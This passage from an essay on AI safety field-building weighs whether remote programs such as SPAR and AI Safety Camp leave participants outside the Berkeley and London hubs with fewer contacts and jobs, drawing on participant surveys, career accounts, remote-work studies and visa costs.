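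Current addresses aren't enough to fill the gap. A Ugandan who joined SPAR from Kampala and now works in London would appear on LinkedIn as based in London, although she is the kind of success the access argument predicts. The count has to use the country on each person's application form. Kairos has already identified its 80 people by name, so if it kept their applications, it could produce a first version in an afternoon. It would also need to publish the number of participants from each country, including those who never found a job.

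## Surveys, testimony and experiments on whether remote participants integrate less

If remote participants do end up with fewer jobs, critics would expect the problem to start with making fewer contacts. None of the three programs has published how many people in the field its participants knew before and after taking part. But AI Safety Camp has asked participants in its online editions how likely they would be to contact a teammate for help, and how likely to contact someone on another team. The table gives the average answers, which appear to be out of 5.

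| Edition | Joined | Forms returned | Would ask a teammate | Would ask someone on another team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (2020) | 24 | 19 | 4.33 | 3.28 |
| 5 (2021) | 22 | 19 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 (2022) | 45 | 19 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| 8 (2023) | 65 | 34 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| 9 (2024) | 122 | 44 | 4.11 | 2.50 |

Participants have always been willing to ask a teammate, but since 2022 their average willingness to ask anyone else has been below the midpoint of the scale. Someone who makes contacts only within a team of about five has few people to ask about jobs.

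Going online can't explain the decline, because all five editions were online. Growth may have contributed, since the camp became five times as large, but the score didn't consistently follow the camp's size. It fell between 2020 and 2021, when the camp didn't grow, and stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, when the camp nearly doubled. Another possible explanation is that project leads have recruited their own teams since the eighth edition, so people now join a project more than they join a camp.

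With only 19 forms, a change of a quarter of a point could easily be noise, but the whole fall from 3.28 to 2.50 is probably real. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the fall would be a little over twice its standard error. The response rate also dropped from 79 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2024. People who skip a feedback form probably feel less attached to the camp, so the true recent scores may be even lower.

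AISC never put these questions to an in-person camp, but it did ask people at the three camps in 2018 and 2019 how they felt about their team and about the participants in general. Participants in general scored at least as high as the team each time (4.6 against 4.3 in Gran Canaria, for example). Liking people isn't the same as being willing to ask them for help, and those camps had at most 28 participants. Still, the in-person scores don't show the gap of a point or more between teammates and everyone else.

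Overall satisfaction with AI Safety Camp was lower online. The in-person camps scored between 4.46 and 4.76 and the online ones between 3.83 and 4.16, though the camp reworded the question when it moved online. Participants also became less likely to recommend the camp to a friend. But these results don't show that online participants made fewer contacts, since people would probably enjoy ten days in Gran Canaria more than a spring of video calls even if they made the same number of contacts in both.

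Socializing scored 3.31 out of 5 at AISC's 2019 camp in Madrid and 3.39 online a year later. These similar scores are weak evidence that socializing survived the move online, because AISC described the Madrid camp as "probably our least well-organised edition". The two earlier camps used a different scale, but by AISC's conversion, the 2018 camp near Prague would have scored 5. AISC left the question off the next form, so there are no later scores.

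Arb also asked alumni in its survey how many other AISC members they had interacted with after the camp. The median was five, roughly the size of one team, and several respondents reported 10 to 15.

### What people already in the field credit

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a survey that Bergal's team ran in 2023 at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organization that funds Kairos. The team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. They answered without a list to choose from.

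The most common answer was university groups, named by 25 percent. Another 12 percent named conferences run by the effective altruism (EA) movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and has supplied many of the people working in AI safety. Only 2 percent, or five people, named an online AI safety course.

The survey reached mostly people who had already entered the field or were close to it, so its poor figures for online programs don't show whether employers are reluctant to hire remote participants. Employers might almost never hire online participants who live far from a hub, or they might hire them as readily as anyone else, but few such people existed before 2023. In either case, few of those participants would be in the sample, and respondents would give most of the credit to in-person contact. The five mentions of the online course are also hard to interpret without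 knowing how many of the 329 respondents had taken it. Five would be impressive out of 20 but poor out of 200.

Bergal adds that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that run this kind of program, and that the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. SPAR began in spring 2023. Even MATS got only six mentions, probably because it was also new.

University groups meet in person, but at the student's own university, so joining one doesn't require moving to a hub. 80,000 Hours, whose advice people can read anywhere, came second with 20 percent, and 11 percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of AI safety. The survey is therefore some evidence that meeting people in person matters, but much weaker evidence that it has to happen in Berkeley or London.

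Bergal admits that the career stories she collected are partly cherry-picked, but they support the critics' case better than the percentages do. They describe chance encounters that would be hard to arrange online. Max Nadeau went to a workshop in the Bay Area expecting to stay three days. Someone he met there offered him a teaching job at a bootcamp, so he stayed six weeks, and the job led to an internship at Redwood Research. Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat.

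Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, did three AI safety internships after graduating in 2020. He calls the one at CHAI, a research center in Berkeley, "a bit of a mess", partly because it was remote with an eight-hour time difference and partly because it didn't suit him. But he says the year as a whole showed him he had realistic job options, and Anthropic then offered him a job.

### Participants and organizers disagree

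Kairos runs both SPAR and the in-person workshops, so its preference for workshops when people are moving into full-time work is some evidence in their favor. It has also committed money to them, with six workshops of about 30 people each planned between June and November 2026. However, its job figures don't separate the workshops from SPAR, and people who fly to a workshop may already be closer to changing careers than the average SPAR mentee. The preference also applies only to the move into full-time work, so a person could do SPAR from home for three months and then travel to a workshop for a few days.

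An AISC alumnus who commented on Arb's assessment thinks the difference is much larger. This person mainly got social encouragement from the camp, a feeling of having permission to try, and guesses that this "works 20x better in person". The alumnus also estimates that perhaps a quarter of the cohort needed such encouragement, so even a huge difference might not matter to most participants.

Another alumnus who replied to the same assessment had just left a job and spent four months on an AISC project. The project's mentors spent a lot of time on EleutherAI, an open research community that works mainly through online chat, so the alumnus started spending time there too. The alumnus then did MATS, followed by funded independent research. In this case, an online project led to more online contacts and then to an in-person program, which fits the access argument.

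For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Charlie Steiner (2022) interviewed a sample of the camp's participants and mentors. He had expected them to care whether they met in person, but they didn't care much, and they tended to think they would prefer the remote version, although they hadn't tried both. People who have arranged their lives around a remote program will naturally like the format, and they can't miss contacts they never had the chance to make. Steiner also concluded that the camp's main value was in letting people test whether research suited them and show others what they could do, neither of which obviously requires meeting in person.

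A 61-year-old writer who was taking part online replied to Steiner that he had joined mostly to learn and make connections. He had made "great and inspiring contacts, even friendships", and expected some of them to last. AISC's program coordinator also replied that connections had mattered a lot to some alumni's careers. The coordinator suspected that conceptual research, unlike machine learning, goes better with spontaneous chats and a flip chart.

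### Accounts from outside the hubs

First-hand accounts by AISC, SPAR or FIG participants in the Global South are scarce. People there who have written about entering the field mostly describe other routes, and their accounts mostly support what critics say about contacts.

The fullest account is by a former editor in Russian-language media who tried to enter AI safety in mid-career and now lives in the United States. This writer thinks missing networks are the hardest barrier because an individual can't do much about them, whereas good public work can partly make up for an unfamiliar degree. A livestream gives access to conference talks, which are often online anyway, but not to hallway conversations. Cultural differences can also be a barrier, because people in the field like a writer to state uncertainty openly and separate claims by confidence, and they may mistake a different style of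 argument for worse thinking. Remote programs could teach these norms explicitly, which would be cheaper than flying people to California to learn them.

*First impressions of the EA/AI safety ecosystem* (2026) is by a newcomer in Bangalore with a background in business software, who had just finished a career bootcamp run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The writer found the field livelier than almost any other, but compares it to a fashionable part of town that most people can only talk about online. The bootcamp helped, but the momentum was hard to keep up afterward. The writer suspects that people share many opportunities in closed conversations and asks readers for corrections.

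In *Mid-Career Transition into High-Impact Roles from South Asia*, a professional in finance and energy asks whether organizations that advertise remote jobs actually hire people in Asia, or prefer Europeans and Americans, without saying so, because of time zones and taxes. If they have that preference, some of the advertised remote jobs are not open to Grace in Kampala, however many people she knows.

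The founders of LANAIS, a Latin American AI safety network, describe local efforts as "often isolated, underfunded, or disconnected from the global conversation". An organizer in Ibadan, Nigeria, made a similar complaint about Africa in an online forum, but a reader replied with several African-led groups, one of which the organizer had never heard of. The organizer resolved to write to the people behind two of them. A single thread produced these introductions, but only after a public complaint, which suggests that at least some of the isolation exists because nobody has the job of introducing people.

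### Two studies of remote work

Research on ordinary companies gives a better idea of how remote work might weaken contacts. Yang, Holtz and colleagues, in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied Microsoft, which told its staff to work from home in March 2020. Some employees had already been doing so. The pandemic disrupted everyone, but only the office workers also changed where they worked, so the extra change in their behavior is an estimate of the effect of remote work itself. This assumes that the pandemic affected both groups equally. The data cover about 61,000 employees in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*

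The share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other business groups fell by about a quarter. Employees added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones, while connections inside each group increased. *The Future of Information Work*, an article on the same research, reports that the share of time spent with weak ties, meaning people one has little contact with, fell by 32 percent. Weak ties are a major source of new information, which in a job search includes news of openings.

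AISC's scores show the same pattern, with strong links inside the team and weak ones outside it. But Microsoft's employees had built their networks in an office and then lost some of the contact, while Grace has no such network to lose. Her alternative to SPAR is probably no contact with the field, so remote work can leave her with more contacts than she had, even if an office would be better for making them. The Microsoft result is much more relevant to someone choosing between SPAR and a funded residency in London.

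SPAR's virtual coffee chats try to fix this by arranging informal meetings online. Bojinov, Choudhury and Lane tested something similar in summer 2020 at a large global company whose internship had gone remote. The economist David McKenzie describes the experiment in the World Bank's *Onboarding summer interns in a virtual work environment*. The researchers randomly divided 1,370 interns into five groups. One group had weekly half-hour video chats with a senior manager and a few other interns, and another had the same chats without the manager. A third could send written questions to managers, a fourth worked on a small group project, and the fifth got nothing extra.

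Interns who met a manager were 4.7 percentage points more likely to get a job offer than those given the written questions, and 7.3 points more likely than those given the group project. They were only 2 points more likely to get an offer than interns who got nothing extra, a difference that was not statistically significant. This implies that interns given the written questions or the project did roughly 3 and 5 points worse, respectively, than those who got nothing extra. Much of the apparent benefit of meeting a manager therefore reflects poor results from the other two activities. McKenzie points out that the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for the number of them, and that they didn't observe what people talked about.

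Choudhury, Lane and Bojinov (2023) report in *Virtual water coolers*, a later version of the paper, that the chats with managers may improve performance and career outcomes when they happen regularly or when the manager and intern match demographically. In McKenzie's account of the earlier version, a match meant the same gender and ethnicity. Choudhury and colleagues also suggest that online socializing has a drawback, because it takes up interns' time.

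The demographic result is discouraging for geographic access because most senior AI safety researchers work in the United States and Britain, so a mentee in Kampala or Dhaka is less likely than one in Berkeley to get a matching mentor. The company also made offers to 91.5 percent of its interns, which left little room for that rate to rise. An introduction may therefore help more in AI safety, where employers turn most applicants away. The experiment had no in-person group, so it didn't measure how much the interns lost by being remote.

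### Adding some time in person

Defenders of virtual programs can accept most of this and reply that people need to meet in person only briefly. The remote track at IAPS, for example, begins with two weeks in Washington, where fellows meet their supervisors, go to policy briefings and get to know each other. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a similar design at MARS, an unpaid research program for students that begins with two weeks in Cambridge and continues online. Meeting first makes sense because video calls are easier with someone you have already spent time with in person.

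However, IAPS does not treat the two weeks as a full substitute for an office. It says fellows who stay in Washington count their relationships with other fellows there among the most valuable parts of the program. Only people with the right to work in the United States can apply for the Washington track.

After its ten-week main program in 2024, MATS ran a four-month extension in which 36 scholars continued their research, about 45 percent of them remotely. Those who went remote mainly cited visas and personal reasons. Scholars asked for more discussion groups and introductions for remote participants, and some described the extension in general as isolating. MATS's exit survey had 16 replies, mostly from people in London, and gives no job outcomes by location, so it is unclear whether the remote scholars did worse. Having an office didn't guarantee contact either, as 17 percent of those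 who signed up for the shared London office used it little or not at all. One piece of advice to future scholars was to meet people even if it means "awkwardly walking up to them".

PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, moved into the same London office in 2024 and reported better integration with the field than the year before. One fellow called it "definitely an improvement over working from home". But PIBBSS also took more senior fellows that year and hired a program director who organized events, and either change could have helped.

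Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* has the strictest in-person requirement of these programs. It does not allow remote participation and expects fellows in the Berkeley office about three days a week, because Constellation regards working alongside more than 100 researchers as a main benefit. Constellation pays for travel, housing and meals and advises on visas. The fellowship takes people who already work on AI safety full-time, so it can't replace SPAR as an entry point, but it could later give SPAR alumni the contacts they lack.

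Local cohorts are a cheaper option. *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a three-month program in Cape Town with ten fellows and mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. In 2026, Apart Research ran a hackathon with 17 physical sites across the Global South. AI Safety México ran two of the sites and also took remote participants, because a single city would have excluded too many people. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* reports that 14 of the 16 people who answered a survey at that site said they were now trying to move into AI safety, but advises treating this result with caution. The Bogotá organizer still encouraged participants to attend gatherings abroad afterwards, including an EA conference in New York and Kairos's workshops.

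One benefit of being in a hub is getting recommendations, but an organization can also recommend someone it has never met in person. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a 2026 panel, says that hiring for non-research roles depends mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field. APEx, a program for Nigerian students, promises its best graduates fellowship referrals and introductions to groups such as MATS and GovAI. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database where programs can share information about promising participants who consent. This could help remote participants most, since people in Berkeley already hear about each other. But Kairos is piloting it with organizations in the United States, and the database will carry over any bias in whom mentors choose to praise. Career fairs help remote participants less when they are held in a hub, like the one described in *AI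 Safety Career Fair and Builders Summit SF Retrospective*.

### Who is left out when travel is required

A short trip is much easier than a move, but it can still require a visa. Rika, a Filipino recruiter now at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Britain, needed one for most of the conferences she attended in an earlier job. A visa for Europe's Schengen area cost £200 to £500, required 40 to 100 pages of paperwork and took about a month. Her move to Britain took six to eight months, compared with two for some colleagues. She works in effective altruism more broadly, but consulates will treat AI safety fellows the same way.

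IAPS supports visa applications with an invitation letter, but it expects to finish choosing fellows in early December for an event that starts on February 22. That leaves less than three months for an application and any appeal. In exceptional circumstances, fellows may start a few weeks late and miss some or all of the event. A fellow who did so because of a refused visa would miss the part of the program meant to make up for being remote.

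Help with travel costs also does nothing for people who can't leave their family or job for two weeks. Grace might manage the two weeks by using up her annual leave. The trip would still be riskier for her than for a Canadian student, who can usually enter the United States without applying for a visa.

Programs could reduce this problem by sending mentors to the participants. Grace can take a bus to Nairobi and doesn't need a visa for Kenya. If a program held its opening week there and flew in a few researchers from London, she would meet some of the people whose recommendations count, and people who need fewer visas would do most of the traveling.
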